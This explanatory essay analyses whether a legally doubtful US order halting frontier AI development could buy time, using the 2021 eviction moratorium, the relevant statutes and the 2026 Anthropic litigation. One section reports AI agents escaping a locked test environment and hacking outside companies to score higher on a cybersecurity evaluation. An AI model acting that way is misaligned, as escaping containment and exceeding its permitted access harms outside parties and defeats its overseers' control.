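# Could a legally doubtful order to halt AI development buy useful time?

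## How could an unlawful order still buy time?

A halt order is a government order that a developer stop training, running or releasing advanced AI systems. No American statute clearly allows one. A president who wanted one quickly would have to stretch existing laws on defence production, export controls or economic emergencies, and a developer could challenge the order in court. Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, found no presidential emergency power that would clearly support a pause. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, thought that existing laws might achieve part of what a federal licensing system for the most capable models would do, but that a full system would almost certainly need new legislation.

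A halt order would therefore be legally doubtful, meaning it would rest on a reading of the law that a court may well reject, though the government issuing it would not know it to be unlawful. A doubtful order still binds until a court suspends it, which takes time. A government might want that time enough to issue an order it expected to lose in court. In August 2021, President Biden publicly used this reasoning for a ban on evictions.

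### The eviction moratorium of August 2021

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress barred some evictions for 120 days. When that ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, imposed a wider one under a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. A federal district court held the CDC's ban unlawful on 5 May 2021, but suspended its ruling while the government appealed. On 29 June the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that suspension in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, also thought the ban unlawful, but he left it standing because it had only a few weeks to run and those weeks would help states hand out rental aid. The Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) recounts this legal chronology.

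The eviction ban lapsed on 31 July 2021. On 2 August, the White House said that the CDC's leaders could not find legal authority for a new one (GlobeSt, *Eviction moratorium extension has a poor chance of passage in Congress*, 2021). Gene Sperling, a presidential adviser, said in a briefing that the president kept pressing "even when legal authority looks slim" (Good Morning America, *Biden White House, under pressure from Democrats, responds on evictions*). The next day, Biden told reporters that most constitutional scholars expected a new ban to fail but several thought it might survive, and that "by the time it gets litigated, it will probably give some additional time" to pay out the aid (*Remarks by President Biden on Fighting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2021). The CDC issued the new order that day. It covered counties with high rates of infection, threatened violators with fines of up to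 $250,000 and a year in jail, and was to run until 3 October.

The order lasted 23 days. The landlords went back to the district court, which agreed on 13 August that they were likely to win but thought an earlier appeal ruling prevented it from acting. On the same day Psaki (2021), in *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Eviction Moratorium*, called the order "a proper use of its lawful authority", a much stronger claim than the president had been willing to make. The appeals court refused to intervene on 20 August. The Supreme Court (2021) docket shows an application that day, the government's response on the 23rd and a decision on the 26th. The majority ruled against the order, holding that agencies may not "act unlawfully even in pursuit of desirable ends", and did not mention the president's remark about litigation. Three justices dissented.

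States and cities paid out about $1.8 billion in rental aid during the order's 23 days, if payments ran evenly through August. That was 4 per cent of the $46.5 billion Congress had set aside. They had been slow to spend the money, but they did speed up. *August Treasury Data on ERA1 and ERA2 Show Spending Uptick* (2021), a bulletin of the National Low Income Housing Coalition, reports that they paid out about $2.5 billion in August, $550 million more than in July. That brought the total to $7.72 billion, a sixth of the money, and 18 states had still spent less than a tenth of their first-round allocations. Lawder (2021), in *State, local govts disburse $2.3 billion in Aug. rental aid*, described the pace as well behind what was needed. Payments kept rising after the order ended, reaching nearly $2.8 billion in September, according to the Treasury Department's *More than 510,000 Households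 Received Emergency Rental Assistance in September*.

The feared wave of evictions did not come. Haas, Rangel and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary Analysis*, tracked court filings in 31 cities and six states and found a rise of 1 per cent in the month after the ruling and of 20.4 per cent over three months, from a very low base. Hepburn, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Analysis*, found that filings reached only 64.6 per cent of their historical average at their December peak. The extra time may have helped, but both teams also pointed to income support and state or local protections, and Hepburn and colleagues warned that the overlap makes cause and effect hard to separate. Filings would be expected to stay low that autumn whether the 23 days had helped or had not been needed. The order did shield tenants whose landlords would otherwise have filed in those three weeks, but it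 covered only perhaps a twenty-fifth of the work of getting the money out.

The August order stayed in force because of a suspension that the courts had granted in May for an earlier version of the ban. A new order to halt AI development would start without that protection, but also without a judgment already against it. The CDC's original ban also began with no judgment against it, in 2020, and lasted, with extensions, until the following July.

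Congress had approved the rental aid before the order, too, and officials only had to deliver it. Extra time is most useful when a government already has a plan for using it. But the need for more time becomes a weaker justification as the months pass. The Supreme Court reasoned that three more months of paying out aid had weakened the government's case for keeping the ban, while the harm to landlords had grown.

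### What a halt would stop, and why anyone would want one

Developers make a frontier model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They then refine it with further training, usually called post-training. Staff use the model inside the company to write code and run experiments, sometimes long before the company releases it to customers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, favours a worldwide halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that the halt cover all dangerous activity, potentially including pre-training, post-training and deployment.

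The order's scope matters because the main reason for wanting a halt concerns work inside the companies. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help to build the next one faster. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a scenario in which a new model speeds up a company's research tenfold. The company hands over more and more of the work until its staff can no longer follow the experiments, and within "a few days to a few months" the system far surpasses the best human scientists. They consider this scenario plausible but don't claim it is likely. They want the government to stop development of the dangerous system, secure its weights against theft and convene experts, all within 48 hours of spotting the signs. An order that covered only public release would not stop this research inside the company, and an order against new training runs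 would still let existing models keep doing research.

By the summer of 2026 people inside the industry were voicing the same worry. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI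 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. They asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary. None of this was a request for an immediate order, let alone a legally doubtful one.

### How courts suspend an order

A company that objected would sue, and would probably begin by asking for a temporary restraining order (TRO). This short emergency court order, normally limited to 14 days and renewable once, would let the company resume work until a hearing. After the hearing, the judge could grant a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the halt order until the case is decided. A decision can take months or years, so the early rulings matter most for a halt meant to last weeks.

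A stay is a court's suspension of a lower court's ruling, or of a government action, during an appeal or review. A company might obtain a stay of the halt order, or the government might obtain a stay of the injunction, which would put the halt back into effect. Judges consider whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. In May 2021 the district court thought the government unlikely to win on evictions but granted a stay anyway, because the case raised a serious legal question and the other considerations favoured the government. A government with a weak legal argument can therefore gain extra weeks when the stakes are grave.

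Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once the dispute has ended, often because the government has withdrawn the order. A president could therefore, in principle, issue a halt order, use the time and withdraw the order before any court ruled on it. But courts make exceptions where the government remains free to do the same thing again, so this is less safe than it sounds.

### The argument for AI

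No one appears to have published the full argument as it applies to AI, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. The danger is concentrated in a short period, so that a stop of weeks or a few months covers a meaningful part of it. The rapid takeoff that Wasil and colleagues describe would fit. Evidence on how quickly AI research is accelerating, and on how quickly a stopped laboratory catches up, bears on this.

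2. Developers comply at once. The nearest test is the directive of June 2026 by which Washington had AI models withdrawn from use, and in particular how fast the companies obeyed and what work went on behind closed doors.

3. Courts take longer to suspend the order than the danger takes to pass, or than the remedy takes to apply. Here the useful evidence is the record of earlier contested orders, together with the speed at which technology companies have won emergency relief.

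4. Somebody puts the time to use. The rental-aid figures are a warning about this, since a programme with money and staff already in place got through only a small part of its work in 23 days. For AI the question is which safety repairs, security measures or laws could be ready within weeks.

5. The benefit exceeds the legal and political cost. Estimates of the lasting delay belong on one side. On the other are the damage to the rule of law, the precedent for later presidents and the chance that a lawful measure would have gained the same time.

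The conclusion that a president might reasonably issue a halt order while expecting to lose in court depends on all five premises. For example, if the laboratories obey for a month and make up the lost ground in the next, the order's time in force (the number of days developers actually obey it) is a month, but its net delay (the setback left after subtracting work that continued and later catching up) is almost zero.

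Compliance also affects how quickly the courts act, because a court acts only when somebody sues. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quoted an endorsement in which OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. A company that would like to slow down but fears its rivals might welcome an order that binds them all, and choose not to challenge it. A doubtful order could then last much longer than its legal merits would suggest. However, a single plaintiff could be enough to end it, and the laboratory that expects to lose most from a pause has a strong reason to sue.

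Parts of this argument have been published. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question whether a president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what powers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, claimed in a 2026 post that the US government could already require companies to pace frontier development. One reader objected that no law permits this and that a single district judge could freeze any such rule. Another replied that presidents can do quite a lot by edict, regardless of the law. Neither added that a judge's freeze might come too late to matter.

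The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, an essay prompted by the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, argued for emergency presidential control over AI companies and added that in a true emergency a president could defy an adverse Supreme Court ruling. The argument from delay assumes instead that the president obeys the court when it rules, and much of whatever appeal it has depends on that assumption. Critics may answer that there is little difference between delay and defiance. Nonzero's *Trump's Time-Release AI Power Grab*, a commentary from mid-2026, warned that the authority the president had just asserted over the spread of AI models would become easier to abuse as the models improved, and obeying the courts in one case does not resolve that concern.

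### Three things the time could be for

Supporters of a halt can mean different things by "time", and an order that succeeds for one purpose may be useless for another.

Delay may be valuable even if the order comes with no plan for using it. Altman spoke of slowing development to allow "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. This hardening happens as many people fix software, train staff and adjust institutions without anyone directing them. On this view, every week of delay helps. But only net delay counts, and hardening is slow enough that a few weeks of it may be hard to detect.

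A halt might instead give a developer time to repair a specific fault, such as a test environment that fails to contain the agents inside it. This comes closest to the eviction case, because the task has an end and the government can withdraw the order when the work is done. If the repair holds, it remains useful even after the developer has caught up with its original schedule. Whether the halt lasts long enough depends on the task. Wasil and colleagues allow 48 hours for the first emergency steps, including securing a model's weights, but in another of their scenarios a developer wants at least a few months to work out how to contain or control its model. A 23-day order would be long enough for the emergency steps but far too short for the work on containment or control.

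The remaining aim is to give Congress time to act, either by passing a new law or by ratifying, or later approving, something the executive did without clear authority. Barnett and Scher similarly imagine a halt in the United States buying time to negotiate an international one. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post disagreed about how long Congress needs. The reader who objected to the post said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took about eight months after the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act about 15 months after the financial crash. Another replied that in acute emergencies bills have become law within days. The eviction ban gives some support to both views. Congress passed its own moratorium in March 2020, as the pandemic was taking hold, and in December it extended the CDC's version by a month, which the dissenting justices took as a sign that Congress accepted the agency's reading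 of the law. But Congress did not act in the summer of 2021, and the majority held that against the government, noting that Congress had known for weeks that a further extension would almost surely need new legislation.

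## Which laws would a halt order rely on, and how doubtful are they?

The laws a president would be most likely to stretch to justify a halt order are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Bullock and colleagues reviewed eleven existing sources of power and ranked the defence, export and economic emergency laws near the top and section 706 lower down.

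A purely domestic halt is the hardest case for all four laws. Suppose an American company is training a model in a data centre it owns in Texas. Its engineers are American, and for now only its own staff will use the model. A halt is mainly meant to stop this kind of work.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Once a president has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad, IEEPA allows the government to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions involving a foreign country or foreign national. Presidents use the act often, mostly for sanctions. It was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that Bullock and colleagues counted under the National Emergencies Act. To justify a halt, the government would argue that foreign spies and hackers make frontier models dangerous, and that every large training run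 involves foreign money, customers, staff or chips. Banning those dealings would stop the run.

The Texas company, however, is not dealing with anyone when it runs chips it already owns. The government could use IEEPA to cut off the company's foreign subscribers or its next shipment of hardware, but using it to stop the training would all but erase the act's requirement of a foreign transaction. The act also exempts "informational materials" under the Berman Amendment. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that an AI model and its outputs arguably fall within that exemption.

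In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs. The act expressly allows prohibitions, and a halt is a prohibition, so the ruling hurts a halt order less than it hurts tariffs. But the order would have to prohibit something foreign.

### The Defense Production Act

Of the four statutes, only the DPA was designed to direct American industry in general. Its first title lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. It also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to whatever extent seems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and official guidance extends these powers to cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. Bullock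 and colleagues suggest two ways to use them on AI. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or it could order the other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. A halt would extend either restriction to every AI developer.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the DPA's text and history are about boosting production and securing supplies. Mehra was objecting to President Biden's 2023 requirement that AI developers report on their training and safety tests, a much milder measure than a halt. When critics argued against that requirement on the grounds that the DPA is for promoting production, not restricting it, Bullock and colleagues thought the argument legally dubious.

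*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers during the Korean War. Supporters of a halt order could point out that this restricted the civilian producers. Opponents could reply that the metal went to somebody else, whereas a halt would leave the chips idle, which is hard to call an allocation. The order would look more like rationing if it gave the computing time to another user, such as a government team looking for software flaws, though a judge might still treat it as a halt.

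Courts have had little chance to settle any of this. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but Bullock and colleagues say the Biden administration never invoked it. Neither describes a president using it to stop an industry. Disobeying a DPA order is a crime, which makes the law attractive to a president who wants to act quickly. Rozenshtein expects a company that received such an order to comply under protest and challenge it in court immediately.

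The act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The earlier date was 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A stopgap funding bill extended it, as set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. A separate bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would add five years.

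The DPA's allocation power has an expiry date, though a few other sections of the act do not. If Congress let the power lapse, a president would lose the best statutory argument for a domestic halt. Mehra notes that the act lapsed in September 1990 and was out of force during the Gulf War.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Lawyers often cite this provision as section 606, its number in the US Code. In a proclaimed war or national emergency, subsection (c) lets the president close or take over radio stations. It also covers any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Computers give off radiation in that range, so a government could try to describe a data centre as a collection of such devices. If a court agreed, the president could close the data centre without needing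 a foreign transaction or a defence contract.

But a server is not what people ordinarily mean by a navigational aid. The phrase suggests a transmitter that an aircraft or ship could steer by, and the government would have to argue that almost any networked machine could do the same job. Bullock and colleagues think the definition "could arguably encompass" most of the computers used for AI, but they call using the law this way completely unprecedented and doubt that it will happen. A clause about navigation would also be an odd place for Congress to give presidents the power to switch off the country's computers.

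### The Export Control Reform Act

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology under this act. It can act quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company alone to get an export licence, without public rulemaking. In August 2022 it used one to stop Nvidia selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence. In June 2026 it used another to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both models for everyone. The letter to Anthropic also cited a provision of the act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

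An export law can reach activity inside the United States because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in America as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers model weights the best fit for these controls, because the weights are the technology itself. A licence requirement for weights would shut out engineers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A laboratory that depended on them might have to stop work for a while, but the Texas company could continue because its staff are American.

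The government would need a different rule for that company, one that forbids Americans to "support" the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons without a licence. Support includes any service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" such work, even if nothing is exported. The government could argue that training a model able to design a pathogen counts as support. A developer would answer that it doesn't know of any weapons programme it is helping, and that a chemistry textbook might also need a licence under this reading. The rule also doesn't address a common reason for wanting a halt, which is the fear that the developer will lose control of its own system.

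Existing export controls may also not cover access over the internet. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, someone who sends a prompt to a model never sees its weights or source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

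### Presidential power when Congress has been silent

All these readings have to pass two more general tests. One comes from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case of 1952, in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's takeover of the steel mills. Jackson sorted presidential acts by whether Congress had authorised them, opposed them or done neither. A president has the most power when acting with Congress's express or implied authorisation. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and whether the act is lawful may depend on the urgency of events. When a president acts against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb" and can rest only on whatever powers the Constitution gives the president alone.

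A government defending a halt would cite one of the four statutes to argue that the order falls in the first category. If the court rejected its reading, the argument would move to the other two categories. The government would say that Congress has never forbidden a pause in AI development, so the order falls in the zone of twilight, where an emergency favours the president. The company would reply that Congress did set limits when it confined IEEPA to foreign transactions and exempted informational materials, and that a president who ignores those limits is defying Congress.

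The company probably has the stronger argument where a statute's own limits cover the case. Its argument is weaker if it relies on AI bills that Congress has failed to pass, since bills fail for many reasons. Even where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the government would need to rely on the president's own constitutional powers. It would usually cite those over war and foreign affairs, which provide little support for an order against an American company working at home.

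The second test is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they read a statute as giving the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it ended the eviction ban in 2021. The power to stop one of the country's largest industries is plainly that important, and none of the four statutes mentions AI.

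A president could not count on courts to relax the major questions doctrine in an emergency. In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "there is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" and that a connection with foreign affairs does not displace it either (Reason, 2026). A domestic halt would not even have a connection with foreign affairs.

However, only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined those parts of his opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The other three justices in the majority rejected the tariffs without relying on the doctrine. A halt order might therefore fail even if the doctrine didn't apply, because a judge could find that the ordinary meaning of the law's words doesn't authorize it.

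The DPA stands the best chance on both counts. Rozenshtein notes that Congress clearly meant it to authorise some kinds of compulsion, but that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. A halt would be especially hard to defend because it is about as far from such access as a demand can get.

Some people who want AI restricted also expect the doctrine to be a serious obstacle. One is Scher, who co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's halt proposal. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the doctrine will require Congress to pass legislation before agencies can run an approval system for AI models. They allow that emergency powers may cover dangerous AI "in a true emergency", but they don't work out how.

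### Is training a model speech?

A developer would also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. Rinehart relies on *Bernstein* and *Junger*, two cases brought in the 1990s by researchers who challenged export rules that stopped them from publishing encryption programs. Appeals courts in both cases treated source code as a form of expression. Rinehart also cites the legal scholar John Villasenor, who sees a good but untested argument that the First Amendment protects using lawfully gathered data to train a large model. If that argument is right, a halt might be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional.

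The government would reply that training is conduct, not speech, because the order would require a company to stop running chips regardless of what the finished model might have produced. Mark and Scher offer some support for this. They think the algorithms engineers write and discuss are probably protected, but that the weights are not, because weights are instructions to a machine and nobody uses them to exchange ideas. They liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the *Bernstein* appeals court declined to treat as speech. They also note that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

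Critics can answer that an order regulating conduct can still restrict speech, as seizing a printing press would. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, and a developer could argue that it makes the same kind of editorial choices when it decides how to train a model. That argument seems stronger against an order to retrain a model, which would change its output, than against an order to switch off the chips for a month.

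The speech objection would be weakest if the order covered only large training runs. It would be strongest if the order also stopped staff from publishing research, since Mark and Scher think the government would then have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The order's procedure also matters. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a system of approvals for AI models partly because it would include safeguards for developers, and a letter that arrived on a Friday evening would have few. Developers would probably raise the speech claim even if they doubted it would win, because courts usually count even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm.

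### The disclaimer in Executive Order 14,409

The developer's lawyers would also cite Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

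A challenger could cite this as evidence that the White House did not regard compulsory control of AI development as a routine use of existing law, which would help a major questions argument. The company could also ask what changed between June and the day of the halt, and an agency that couldn't explain its reversal would look arbitrary. The voluntary arrangement would also show that the government had a gentler option and had chosen it before.

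But the clause is a weak legal barrier. It limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that other laws give to agencies. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A flat halt is arguably not a licensing requirement, and the president could repeal the clause in the halt order itself. The administration sent its export letter to Anthropic ten days after issuing the clause, so it evidently did not feel bound by it.

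### From doubtful to unlawful

Legal doubt comes in degrees. A reading of a statute is plausible if a fair-minded judge could accept it without ignoring any of the words. It is strained if it gives the words an unnatural meaning, or allows a use so new and large that Congress is unlikely to have intended it. An order is known to be unlawful when the officials who issue it don't believe their own legal argument, perhaps because their lawyers have told them it fails or a court has already rejected it.

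Export controls on weights are legally plausible, but they would not stop the Texas company. The DPA is the best candidate for that. A DPA order redirecting the company's chips to other work would be between plausible and strained, while one that left them idle would be strained. Using IEEPA or the weapons-support rule against domestic training would be even more strained, and section 706 is the weakest basis.

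Whether an order is known to be unlawful depends on what officials believe. The August 2021 order halting evictions came close to being knowingly unlawful, because the White House had publicly doubted its legality. A president who lost in court and then reissued an order on the same facts and the same reading of the law would be knowingly acting unlawfully.

How long an order might last also depends on the kind of legal defect it has. Whether a server is a "navigational aid" is a pure question of law, so a judge could decide it within days using only the statute, the order and both sides' written arguments. The order may still stay in force for a time after a ruling against it. In the tariff cases, the lower courts ruled against the government but paused their own rulings, and the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

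Disputes over facts take longer. Rozenshtein found the legal authority for the June letter plausible but the facts murky, since Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous a flaw in the model's safeguards was. A court would have to hear evidence on this, and some of it might be secret. Executive Order 14,409 calls for a classified process for testing what models can do in cyberattacks, and it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". If the government based a halt on that decision, the company might have to dispute test results it was not allowed to see. Judges are reluctant to overrule the executive on such matters, particularly in the first days of a case.

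A president who mainly wanted time would therefore do best to rely on a broad statute and a secret finding of danger. The company's best response would be to argue that the statute does not allow a halt even if the finding is entirely true, which would make the case a question of law again. This argument would be strong against a purely domestic halt, because the main weakness of such an order is its legal basis, which secret evidence cannot fix.

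## How quickly could a developer get the order suspended?

A developer might get a halt order suspended in about three days if a judge thinks it plainly unlawful, or wait more than six months if the courts defer to the government. The best evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". A court in California suspended most of the government's measures 34 days after the first of them. A court in Washington still had not suspended a related measure after eight months.

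### The first days

If the order took effect on a Monday, the company's lawyers could file a complaint in a federal district court by Tuesday, with a motion for a temporary restraining order (TRO) and sworn statements from executives about the damage. They would sue the officials who enforce the order, because courts are reluctant to issue injunctions against a president personally. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge grant a TRO before the government has responded, but only if the company would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime and its lawyers explain why the judge shouldn't wait. A judge would rarely need to rule without hearing from the government, since the Justice Department can send a lawyer to a hearing within a day. If the order looked plainly unlawful, the judge could suspend it by Thursday.

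A more cautious judge would skip the TRO and set a short timetable for a preliminary injunction, giving each side a few days to file evidence and arguments. That could take two or three weeks, and the halt would continue throughout.

The test for an injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and courts use much the same test for a temporary restraining order (TRO). Like the test for a stay, it has four parts: the chance of winning, irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest. Courts treat the last two as one when the opponent is the government. Harm is irreparable if money could not make up for it later. Companies usually cannot recover damages from the federal government for an unlawful order, so even lost revenue can count as irreparable harm.

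A strong legal argument may not be enough to get the order suspended. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar because the need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales. A government defending a halt would make the same kind of argument about the danger of letting AI training resume.

### Stays and the Supreme Court

A company that wins an injunction may still have to wait, because the government can ask the judge, and then the appeals court, to stay the injunction during the appeal. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the government would have to make a "strong showing" that it is likely to win.

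An administrative stay is easier to get. Courts use it to preserve the status quo for a few days while the judges read the papers, often without deciding who has the better argument. In a halt case, the two sides would disagree about what the status quo is. The government would want the chips to stay idle, while the company would want to continue the training run that the injunction had just allowed. A one-week administrative stay of the injunction would extend the halt by a week, even if the government then lost.

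The government normally cannot appeal a temporary restraining order (TRO), because it expires so soon. That gives a company that wins one some protection, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court treated a TRO in a dispute over education grants as an injunction and allowed the government to challenge it.

The final step is an application to the Supreme Court's emergency docket, where the justices decide urgent requests, usually on written arguments alone. The application goes first to the justice responsible for that part of the country, who normally refers an important one to the full court. Five votes decide it, and there is no deadline. The landlords who challenged the eviction ban in August 2021 got a decision in six days. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), about birthright citizenship, the government applied in March and waited until late June because the Court chose to hear oral argument. Meanwhile,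 the lower court's ruling usually remains in effect, so delay at the Supreme Court helps whichever side won below.

### Anthropic's case in California

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon (now called the Department of War), announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from sensitive defence contracts.

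These procurement measures restricted who could buy from Anthropic, but the company could still train and release models, and on 7 April it announced a project built around a new one, Mythos. The litigation is therefore good evidence of how fast courts move in an AI dispute, but weaker evidence of how they would treat an order to halt development.

Anthropic sued on 9 March and asked for a temporary restraining order (TRO) and a preliminary injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* sets out what followed. Judge Rita Lin held a conference the next day and decided to skip the TRO so that the government had time to respond and she had a fuller record. The government responded on 17 March, Anthropic replied on 20 March, and Lin held the hearing on 24 March. She granted the injunction on 26 March, 17 days after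 Anthropic sued.

She then paused her ruling for seven days so that the government could ask the appeals court for a stay. Anthropic did not object. Bloomberg's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that the Justice Department filed its notice of appeal on 2 April. The department never sought an emergency stay, and the injunction took effect.

The injunction took effect 34 days after the first measures. The company spent ten days preparing its suit, the court took 17 to decide, and the hold added seven. A developer with idle chips would probably sue sooner and would certainly oppose the hold.

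The measures did a good deal of damage in that time. Some agencies cut off access to Claude on the day of the president's post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Three deals worth over $180 million in total fell through close to signing, and three government contractors ended their contracts or were told by the government to do so. Anthropic's finance chief projected that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

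Part of this damage came from an announcement with no legal force. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said he knew of no statute that allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, and agreed that the announcement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". By then, customers had been reacting to it for nearly four weeks. This supports the view that an order can work for a while without a sound legal basis, though some customers may have been reacting to the formal designation or to the president's hostility.

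On the balance of harms, the government argued that a hostile supplier might sabotage an AI model used in national security systems. Lin gave this no weight because her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She concluded that the balance decisively favoured Anthropic, citing likely violations of the Constitution, losses that could cripple the company and the risk of silencing debate about AI safety.

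The same reasoning would not defeat the government's argument in a halt case. An injunction would let the developer restart the training run that the government considered dangerous, and officials could not avoid the danger by choosing another supplier. The judge would have to decide how likely a catastrophe was, probably within days and on disputed evidence.

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond and had gone beyond the supply chain statute. She refused to grant another seven-day hold because the government, which requested it, had obeyed her injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

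Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government's side, agreed that national security should not end judicial review. But he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

### Anthropic's case in Washington

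Hegseth had designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to that kind of designation go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed there on 9 March too, and two days later it asked for an emergency stay of the designation. The court refused the stay on 8 April, four weeks after the request.

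The D.C. Circuit (2026) turned to the balance of harms without deciding whether the designation was lawful, because it considered the legal questions "novel and difficult" and found almost no precedent on them. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought the harm was mainly financial. They noted that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. They also quoted him telling staff that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had climbed to second place in the app store.

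The court weighed this against the effect of a stay on the military, which would have to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical AI during an armed conflict. On the other side, the judges saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

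The two courts reviewed different measures under different statutes, so their rulings do not directly contradict each other. But they assessed the same harm differently. Lin treated the injury to free speech as serious and continuing, while the D.C. Circuit saw no sign that Anthropic had stopped speaking and so treated the harm from the retaliation as financial.

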